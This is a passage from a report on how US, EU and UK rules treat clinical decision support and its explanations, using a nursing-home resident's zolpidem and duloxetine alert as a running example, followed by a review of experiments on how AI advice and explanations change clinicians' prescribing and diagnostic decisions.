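In another failing example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling states its purpose, users and patients. Despite the large dataset and this labelling, the FDA classes it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

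In the Cures Act, "basis" could mean either the evidence for the advice or the facts and steps that produced it. These are largely the same for a written rule, but they can differ for a language model, because a genuine quotation may support advice that the model reached in some other way. The FDA appears to want both, since it faults the depression software for not providing evidence and the mammogram software for not showing the key variables. It does not name a method for showing those variables, though feature attribution might be acceptable despite its limits.

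When asked about large language models at the town hall, Deoras said that such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its advice, and he referred developers to the same general recommendations. That answer is lenient, or at least incomplete. A supplier can display the guideline passages its model retrieved, but it will struggle to describe the model's training text well enough for a prescriber to judge whether that text represents frail people of 86.

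### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not accept that professionals can independently review advice on critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have the time. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which it expects to grow under time pressure. In its guidance, the FDA distinguishes two resulting errors, following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

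Software that flags low potassium when someone prescribes digoxin can stay outside device regulation, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from symptoms and a blood level, and then indicates an antidote, is a device. The time frame of a prediction does not by itself determine whether software is a device. The guidance treats predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a device function, but Deoras said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours is one.

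The recommendation about the resident's sleeping pill passes the FDA's urgency test, because she has taken the pill for four years and the decision is not an emergency. The FDA judges urgency by the task the supplier intends the software for, and assumes that a professional with a non-urgent task has time to read the explanation. But an off-site prescriber who works through thirty alerts at the end of the day may spend ten seconds on this one.

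### One recommendation or several

Advice that is too specific can fail the FDA's condition on recommendations. The FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or not, as support for the professional's judgement, but it regards a single specific treatment output or directive as replacing or directing that judgement.

In 2026 the FDA softened this position. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the agency intends to exercise enforcement discretion. This means the software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Deoras confirmed that software giving a single risk score also qualifies where giving one is clinically appropriate, and the guidance's examples include an estimate of complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A score for the 90-day risk of an adverse drug event, like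 the one from Daegu, could presumably qualify if the supplier met the condition on independent review.

The example closest to the care of older people is software that drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment. It uses the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, and may name possible medicines. A professional must be able to review, revise and finalise the plan. If the software also analysed brain scans, it would be a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

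This example seems out of place under a policy for cases with only one appropriate option. Two good geriatricians could easily write different plans for the same patient with dementia, and many drugs they might consider are on the Beers list. At the town hall, Deoras was careful to say that the discretion applies on the assumption that there is one clinically appropriate output. The guidance does not explain who decides whether there is only one, and the supplier will usually make that decision first.

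The recommendation "Taper zolpidem" has the same problem. The Beers criterion on falls allows an exception, so tapering may not be the only appropriate course. A supplier would have a stronger case if the screen offered a choice between tapering zolpidem and continuing it for a stated reason. The advice to reconsider duloxetine already leaves several options open.

### Software for residents and families

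The exemption covers only advice to health care professionals, a group the FDA defines broadly to include registered and licensed practical nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and social workers. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. If the nursing home sent its zolpidem message to the resident's daughter through a family app, the app's function would be a device, even though a function that showed the same message to a nurse might not be.

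Software that counts as a device does not always need a full review before sale. The FDA has other policies for software used by the public, and under some of them it does not enforce the requirements for lower-risk functions. But a longer explanation on the daughter's phone would not qualify the app for the exemption, because the law makes no exception for lay people who can follow the reasoning.

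### Certification and the end of source attributes

A separate US rule required much more specific disclosures, but only from health record systems certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals and doctors have good reason to buy certified systems because their Medicare payments depend on it. In ONC's survey data, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had one in 2024. Nursing homes were never part of that payment scheme, so their record systems may not be certified.

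Certified systems had to support "source attributes", standard facts about where a piece of decision support comes from. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, lists 13 for evidence-based tools such as Beers alerts and 31 for predictive tools. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) begins the evidence-based list with the bibliographic citation and the developer who translated the research or guideline into software. Aidbox's *Source attributes*, a vendor's copy of the list, continues with the funding source, the release and revision dates, and whether the tool uses patient details such as race, sex or date of birth.

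These attributes cover what a rule trace leaves out, such as who paid for Practice Fusion's pain alert or which edition of the Beers Criteria a system uses. The FDA's items do not include the funder, and its guidance expressly does not address the labelling of decision support that a drug company distributes itself or through someone else.

The facts required for predictive tools resembled a longer version of the FDA's items. The law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists the intended use, target patients and users, known risks, training data and external validation. AHIMA's summary adds performance measures, uses the developer cautions against, and a schedule for updates. People in the field call this set of facts a "model card".

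ONC proposed to drop the model card in December 2025, as part of a deregulatory package known as HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the package. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged.

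The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes all the source attributes for both evidence-based and predictive tools, effective December 28, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept these removals even though it scaled back much of the package, cutting 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34.

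According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC pointed to developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with this information. This is plausible, because the Edmonton doctors rarely opened the evidence behind their alerts. But a funding statement is more useful to the committee that decides whether to switch on an alert than to a prescriber in the middle of a ward round, and the committee needs to read it only once.

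Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to now having to vet AI tools themselves. A large hospital can write disclosure into its contracts, but a nursing home with forty beds has less bargaining power. The nursing home also loses a standard list it could have copied into a purchase agreement, even if its own system was never certified. ONC has left open a return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

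Certified systems must still let users give feedback on evidence-based tools. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum contents of a feedback record as the intervention, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. A hospital can use these records to find rules that its prescribers keep rejecting, but they don't show prescribers what the advice is based on.

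### The European Union

EU law has no exemption for advice that a professional can check. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about French rules for prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice decided that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it never acts on the body. The court applied an older directive, but the Medical Device Regulation that replaced it has a broadly similar definition of a device. An interaction alert that is exempt from device regulation in the United States is therefore usually a medical device in the EU.

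Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class of software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

| Possible effect of a decision based on the information | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

The resident's system could arguably be class IIb, because a fall can lead to a hip operation. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's compliance. Some older software that manufacturers could certify themselves under the directive may stay on sale until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions. The regulation requires instructions that cover the software's intended purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance and its remaining risks, but it does not require a patient-specific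 explanation of each recommendation.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that use AI and need assessment by a notified body. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any technical capability to explain its output. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups and requirements for input data. Much of this overlaps with the FDA's items, but "where applicable" gives providers considerable discretion.

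Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. In the resident's case, the prescriber must be able to leave the zolpidem unchanged. Article 14 does not specify what the screen should show the prescriber while she decides.

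Both articles apply later than planned. An amending law, which entered into force in July 2026 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also postponed the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2, 2027. The duties for devices could change again before they start, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would lower the class of some software and take devices out of the direct scope of these articles.

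The AI Act may not cover software that follows written rules. It defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to generate its output, and its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people. A rule engine that just applies the Beers Criteria would then be a medical device but not an AI system. Articles 13 and 14 would apply to risk models and language models, which are harder to explain.

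Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they consider the effect on their health, safety or rights to be adverse. This right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, such as software that decides who is eligible for public health services or triages emergency patients. Software that advises on tapering zolpidem is not listed. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different part of the Act, and that classification does not bring them under Article 86. The separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them is also limited to Annex III systems.

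The resident might instead rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. This rule doesn't apply if the prescriber considers the recommendation and makes her own decision, but it might if she approves every recommendation without reviewing it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it.

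### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from directives that the EU has since replaced. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually considers decision support software a device if it applies automated reasoning, such as a dose calculation, rather than only displaying reference material. As in the EU, software is not exempt because it explains its recommendations clearly. However, much of this software falls into the lowest class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA has long planned to move some of it into a higher class.

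The MHRA's most direct advice on explanation is a set of principles on the transparency of machine-learning devices, which it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2024. These non-binding principles encourage developers to communicate a device's intended use, performance, risks and limitations and, where possible, how the model reaches its output. Suppliers to the National Health Service in England must meet a clinical safety standard that requires a hazard log and a safety case. The log and safety case go to the organisation that installs the software, and a prescriber may never see them.

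In September 2025 the MHRA convened the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, which the MHRA planned to publish in 2026. Alastair Denniston, a professor and clinician, chairs the commission, and Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, is his deputy. Its members include clinicians, regulators, technology companies and patient representatives. The commission cannot make rules, so British suppliers have no equivalent of the FDA's list until the MHRA or Parliament acts on its advice.

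### The resident's alert, with and without its basis

The table compares a bare alert with an explanation that covers the FDA's items. In this example, the system uses rules coded from the Beers Criteria. The supplier's quality requirements and test results are invented.

| | Bare alert | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Taper zolpidem. Reconsider duloxetine. | Zolpidem: consider tapering, or continue if safer alternatives are not available. Duloxetine: consider a lower dose, another treatment or no change. |
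| Patient-specific facts | None | Woman, 86, 52 kg. Two falls in three months. Zolpidem 5 mg nightly for four years. Creatinine 1.24 mg/dL this week, 0.90 eight months ago. Estimated clearance 27 mL/min. |
| Missing or unexpected values | None | Creatinine is up 38%. If it is still rising, true clearance is below 27. The weight has no date. The time of the falls and the purpose of the duloxetine are not coded. |
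| How the rules apply | None | 2023 Beers Criteria. Zolpidem after falls: avoid unless safer alternatives are not available (strong recommendation, high-quality evidence). Duloxetine's class after falls: same advice (strong, moderate). Duloxetine with clearance below 30: avoid, because of nausea and diarrhoea (weak, moderate). Zolpidem's labelling reports withdrawal symptoms after abrupt stopping. |
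| Intended user and population | None | Prescribers and pharmacists in nursing homes. Residents aged 65 or over, not in hospice or at the end of life. Not for emergencies. |
| Required inputs | None | Current medicines, falls, age, sex, weight from the past month, creatinine from the past three months. |
| Method and data | None | An expert panel reviewed published studies and voted. Pharmacists coded the criteria. No model learned from patient records. |
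| Validation | None | Pharmacists checked 300 alerts in 12 nursing homes and found that the rule had fired correctly in 288. No study has measured the effect on falls. |

Following the FDA's advice on overload, the designer would put the first four rows on the alert and the others behind a link. The prescriber would still have a lot to read, and the falls deserve more of her attention than the kidney warning. The undated weight also needs checking because the kidney rule depends on it.

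The bare alert gives the prescriber nothing to review, so in the United States its supplier could not easily claim the exemption. In the EU, the system would count as a medical device with either version of the alert. The AI Act would probably not require the longer version, because the system runs on rules that people wrote.

The full explanation still lacks a tapering plan. The prescriber has to decide how large the first reduction should be, how long to wait before the next, and what the night staff should do if the resident lies awake. None of the US, EU or UK rules described here calls for a supplier to provide such a plan, to estimate how many falls the resident might avoid by stopping, or to state whether a replacement for duloxetine would also trigger an alert.

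The FDA also does not ask suppliers to show the resident's goals with a recommendation, although its cognitive-impairment example mentions patient preferences as an input. The EU and UK rules do not require this either. A resident may care more about sleeping through the night than about a somewhat lower risk of falling, or she may be frightened of another fall and glad to give up the pill, but the software can be fully compliant without a field to record either preference.

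## How explanations change prescribers' decisions in experiments

The FDA's exemption assumes that a prescriber who can review the basis for a recommendation won't rely primarily on the software. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by giving clinicians advice, with or without an explanation, and recording what they decide. The advice itself usually influenced some decisions. Explanations sometimes made clinicians follow it more closely, but there is little evidence that they helped prescribers tell good advice from bad.

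### Weight of advice

Many of these experiments ask for a decision twice, before and after the clinician sees the recommendation. The weight of advice measures how far the clinician moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the prescriber in the constructed example plans to taper the resident's zolpidem over 4 weeks. The software advises 12 weeks, and she settles on 10. The weight of advice is (10 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way toward the advice. A value of 0 means she kept her plan, and 1 means she adopted the advice in full. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice and undefined if her first plan already matched it. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop a drug today, only 0 and 1 are possible.

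A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is right. Suppose a fault makes the software recommend a taper of 12 days instead of 12 weeks, and the prescriber shortens her planned taper from 28 days to 16. The weight of advice is (16 − 28) / (12 − 28), which is also 0.75, but the resident now has only 16 days to come off a drug she has used for four years.

An explanation that persuades prescribers to accept more recommendations can also lead them to accept more wrong ones. In the test by Socrates and colleagues, 47% of GPT-4o's recommendations to deprescribe were correct. If an explanation led prescribers to accept 20 more of every 100 such recommendations without helping them tell which were correct, about 9 of the extra 20 would be correct and 11 would be wrong. A useful explanation should therefore lead prescribers to give more weight to correct advice and less to wrong advice.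 An experiment can test for both effects only if it includes some wrong advice.

### Hourly doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. The doctors set the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

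Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four of them for practice. The researchers varied what the screen showed in the other 12:

- the patient's data only;
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data and the doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a system that had learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients;
- the data, the AI's doses and an explanation listing five important features of the patient.

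Different doctors saw the same patient under different experimental conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses with those of doctors who had only the data. The table gives the average size of the difference, whether the dose was higher or lower.

| Information added | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
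| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's doses, with or without the explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. This does not establish that doctors trust software more than their colleagues, because the two sources recommended different amounts. The AI also gave a single figure for each drug, whereas colleagues' doses were shown as a spread, which is harder to follow.

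The explanation made no measurable difference, perhaps partly because of how it worked. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and attaches doses to each group. The explanation listed the features in which the patient came closest to the group's average. A doctor could see why the software had put the patient in that group, but not why people in the group should receive that dose. The nursing-home equivalent would be a message that the resident resembles other women in their eighties who have fallen, followed by advice to taper zolpidem. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

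Nagendran and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. The AI's recommended doses alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. Or the doctors, faced with one demanding decision after another, may have decided early whether to use the explanations.

The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' enthusiasm for AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice.

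Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would have helped. The experiment also gives no reason to expect software to make prescribing more uniform. Doctors differed more from one another when the recommendation was higher than the usual dose and less when it was lower.

### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same research group then tested wrong advice in a more realistic setting. A doctor entered a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. She examined the patient and chose the doses of fluid and vasopressor. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, and she could keep or change her doses.

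The researchers invented the recommendations. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with advice to give an extreme overdose or underdose. Four explanations appeared at once: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important features, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

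In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors whether they would stop a recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

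This is reassuring about large errors, but the researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, so doctors would probably catch fewer mistakes that looked plausible. Stopping 29% of the safe recommendations can also leave patients worse off, if the advice is better than what the doctor would have done.

The dose changes are less reassuring. On average, doctors changed the vasopressor dose by 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice. (They changed fluids more after safe advice, by 80 ml per hour compared with 40 after unsafe advice.) Yet the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the formula divides the change by the distance between the doctor's initial dose and the recommended one, a doctor who moves a small part of the way towards an extreme dose can change the treatment more than one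 who fully accepts a sensible suggestion. A prescriber can therefore reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have prevented harm in a real hospital.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined where the doctors looked, using eye-tracking glasses that worked for 19 of the 38. These doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. The researchers attribute nearly all of the difference to the recommendation itself. They found no clear increase in looks at the explanations, which averaged 94 per case with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

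The doctors also didn't look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from their own knowledge of normal doses. That knowledge would help less with the resident's duloxetine, because "Avoid duloxetine" looks equally reasonable whether her creatinine clearance is 27 or 37. The prescriber has to check the blood result and its date.

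The researchers conclude that explanations did not protect doctors from unsafe advice. However, the experiment could not test this properly, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Doctors therefore had no additional fault to find in the explanation when the dose was dangerous. A better test would pair each wrong dose with the explanation a faulty system would really produce, such as one listing an outdated blood result.

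In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI's dose. The decision stayed the same in 95% of cases, but two junior doctors who had intended to stop an unsafe dose agreed to let it go ahead. Junior doctors were more likely than senior doctors to ask for a second opinion (70% compared with 28%). An off-site prescriber covering several nursing homes at night may have no senior colleague to ask.

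### Explanations in clinical language

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can make clinicians accept more advice. The researchers recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations, and gave them written cases. The clinicians made each decision before and after seeing the software's advice. The advice appeared as a result alone, as a result with SHAP values, or as a result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. The average weight of advice was:

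| Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows (doctors in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Doctors in residency training | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences between formats were statistically significant for the faculty and the doctors in residency training, but not for the fellows. The senior doctors gave the result alone the least weight and changed the most when they saw reasons. The effect also varied by department. In emergency medicine, the average rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the full explanation. In surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

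These results are more favourable to explanations than those from intensive care. A likely reason is that the clinical interpretation gave reasons in doctors' own terms, whereas the AI Clinician's list described how typical a patient was of a group. But no group saw the clinical interpretation without SHAP values, so the SHAP values may have contributed little to the final increase.

A SHAP display for the resident might read "falls: +9 points; hypnotic: +7 points". A clinical version might read "She has fallen twice while taking a nightly sleeping pill, which can impair balance." The second is easier to understand and to check against the record. But it would sound just as convincing if both falls had happened at midday, long after the pill had worn off.

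The researchers measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so higher scores do not mean that patients would have received the right amount of blood. An experiment on insulin came closer to measuring whether treatment decisions were correct. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose doses from 40 patients' records without AI, with the AI's dose, or with the dose and an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with an expert panel's and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

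### Explanations that few clinicians opened

In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) let clinicians choose whether to view the explanation, which all the experiments described so far had shown automatically. They asked 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals whether the patients in 12 written cases could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The clinicians had standard information for every case and, for some cases, also had advice from an AI system, with its explanations on separate pages.

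The clinicians opened the AI explanations only 9% of the time, and slightly more than half of the clinicians looked at one at least once. When they opened an explanation, it took up about a quarter of the time they spent on the case.

Some clinicians told the researchers that they would look further when the software disagreed with them. A low rate of opening explanations would matter less if clinicians opened them mainly in those cases. But a prescriber who agrees with wrong advice has no such prompt, and she most needs to see, for example, that the creatinine result is eight months old. This is another reason to show the facts about the patient on the alert itself, not behind a link.

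Most decisions were similar with and without the software, and the clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a statement from the research network behind the study, presents this as a challenge to concerns about automation bias. But the findings offer little reassurance, because the participants probably knew more about switching antibiotics than most of the doctors who would use the tool. The researchers recruited them through personal networks and the British Infection Association's email list, and a third specialised in infectious diseases.

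The software did affect decisions when it advised against switching. In one case, most clinicians who worked without it chose to switch, while most of those who used it chose not to. Across the experiment, half of the participants disagreed that the software had changed their decisions, so some may not have noticed its influence.

Interviewees described a culture of caution in antibiotic prescribing, and continuing the drip can feel cautious even though doctors often continue it for too long. Nursing homes have a similar problem with old prescriptions, since renewing zolpidem for another month may feel safer than risking a bad week of withdrawal. If the antibiotic result applies there, prescribers would accept advice to continue a drug more readily than advice to taper it, and wrong advice to continue could be particularly hard to notice. This is a guess from a single experiment, but researchers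 could test it fairly easily with cases like the resident's.

### Wrong advice in diagnosis and treatment choices

Diagnoses usually have a known right answer, so it is easier to test what happens when the software is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a dermatology experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with incorrect AI advice. They also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. In a third experiment, with non-clinicians, advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. Participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without assessing its content.

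Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI predictions and explanations affected diagnoses by 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, but this difference could be due to chance.

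One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A prescribing system with a similar bias might treat every fall in an 86-year-old as a side effect of her medicines, and prescribers could easily believe it.

Two studies from 2026 tested explanations written by language models, with different results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step chain of thought. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Neither the short answer nor the list produced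 a statistically significant improvement over no AI.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's mistakes. Better advice could also explain the result. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% when it gave the short answer, while its first choice in the list of five was right in 65%. Adjusting for decision time and text length also reduced the advantage over the control group to 4.6 points.

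In the dermatology study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI prediction alone, a prediction with a written explanation, or similar images for comparison. Among the public, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 14.6% on their own and by 21.1% with an explanation, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Correct predictions with explanations raised it by 13.4%. The explanations thus increased reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and often made people more confident in wrong answers.

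The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best without the explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that explanations harmed their performance. Explanations did make the physicians' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right, which could help a prescriber decide when to ask a pharmacist.

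The two studies are hard to compare. Radiologists could use specialist knowledge to check a chain of thought against a short case description and a scan, whereas the skin explanations often relied on ambiguous visual features that primary care physicians have less training in reading. In the skin study, vague explanations were often more convincing than specific ones. For medication advice, this is a reason to prefer statements that a prescriber can check, such as a dated blood result, to fluent general remarks about frailty.

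The dermatology researchers also found that people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. They suggest asking users to commit to an answer first. The bedside and blood-product experiments already did this, because researchers need an initial decision to calculate the weight of advice. In practice, an alert often appears before the prescriber has decided, so those experiments may underestimate its influence.

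Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found similarly mixed results. Explanations can increase clinicians' trust, but can also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations. Experienced clinicians may benefit less from AI than less experienced ones, although the studies disagree. The reviewers want future research to aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians rely on AI only when its advice is trustworthy. Acceptance increased in the blood-product experiment, but nobody has shown that clinicians would have rejected bad advice presented in the same way, so the increase is not yet a success by that standard.

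### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians often ask for explanations in interviews, as the elderly-care physicians in van Beek and colleagues' study did. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, doctors and nurses wanted more explanation for complex decisions, such as a difficult diagnosis, than for simple ones, such as assigning a bed. One senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations most. In the blood-product experiment, however, explanations changed senior doctors' decisions most.

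Clinicians also like explanations that agree with them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff praised SHAP displays because the highlighted factors matched their experience. One said the most important factor was the one they would have guessed. Matching clinicians' experience is a reasonable test of whether a model makes sense, but a model can emphasise the right factor and still use an old value for it. Another participant said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is," although most found the display intuitive after a short explanation. Participants asked for normal ranges next to the values, which would help them notice an abnormal creatinine.

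Explanations do not always improve survey respondents' opinions of a tool. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations did not significantly change health professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. Those with less expertise found the tool more helpful even without an explanation. Those who most wanted to know the contributing factors found the unexplained output less helpful, so explanations may matter much more to some users than to others.

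Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. Across Nagendran and colleagues' two intensive-care experiments, doctors who rated an explanation as more useful neither followed the explained advice more closely nor spent more time looking at the explanation. In the blood-product study, trust, satisfaction and usability scores did correlate with acceptance, but this doesn't show whether clinicians accepted the right advice.

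*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) examined 31 evaluations of explained decision support and found that researchers typically tested the explanations on small groups of clinicians. More than 80% of the studies used post hoc methods that work with any model, so there is much less evidence about simpler explanations such as rule traces. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two alternatives using ten clinicians, only two of whom thought aloud as they worked. Interviews like these can reveal confusing labels or missing information, but they can't establish whether a display prevents errors.

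A better measure is whether the prescriber goes back to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that trust ratings and final decisions cannot show this when people read medical images. For a medication alert, researchers could record whether the prescriber opens the latest blood results, asks a nurse when the falls happened or looks for the reason a drug was started. They could then put an outdated value in some cases and count how many prescribers notice it.

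### What may carry over to older patients

Few participants in these experiments specialised in the care of older people, and the cases mostly concerned other problems. Intensive-care doctors choose doses for the next hour and can soon see whether blood pressure rises. A nursing-home prescriber who tapers zolpidem may wait weeks to learn whether the resident sleeps badly or falls less. She is also deciding whether to withdraw a long-standing treatment, whereas most of the prescribing experiments concerned starting, dosing or switching one.

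Some findings should apply more widely. Advice can influence a decision even if the prescriber rejects it or doesn't notice the influence, and this has happened with different drugs and different kinds of doctor. Nursing-home prescribers have less time than the antibiotic prescribers did, so they are also unlikely to open optional explanations much more often. The simulated intensive-care cases took more than five minutes each on average, without time pressure, and a prescriber with thirty alerts has far less time for each one.

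The high rejection rate for unsafe advice is less likely to carry over to the care of older people. Intensive-care doctors know the normal dose range for a vasopressor, so they can recognise an extreme dose at once. A prescriber has no comparable range for deciding whether an 86-year-old should keep taking duloxetine, because the answer depends on her pain, her kidney function and what else she could take. The off-site prescriber also can't examine her.

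The poor results for feature lists do not show that a rule trace would fail, because a list of influential features describes a model, while a trace shows facts about the resident that a nurse or pharmacist can confirm. A separate experiment with nursing home prescribers is needed to test whether they would check those facts and whether this would lead them to reject bad advice more often.

The prescribing experiments described here tested how clinicians responded to advice on the screen, but not the other half of automation bias, which is failing to notice problems that the software has not flagged. To test that, researchers would have to leave out some warranted warnings, such as the resident's kidney alert for duloxetine.

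## Why prescribers override recommendations and what they record

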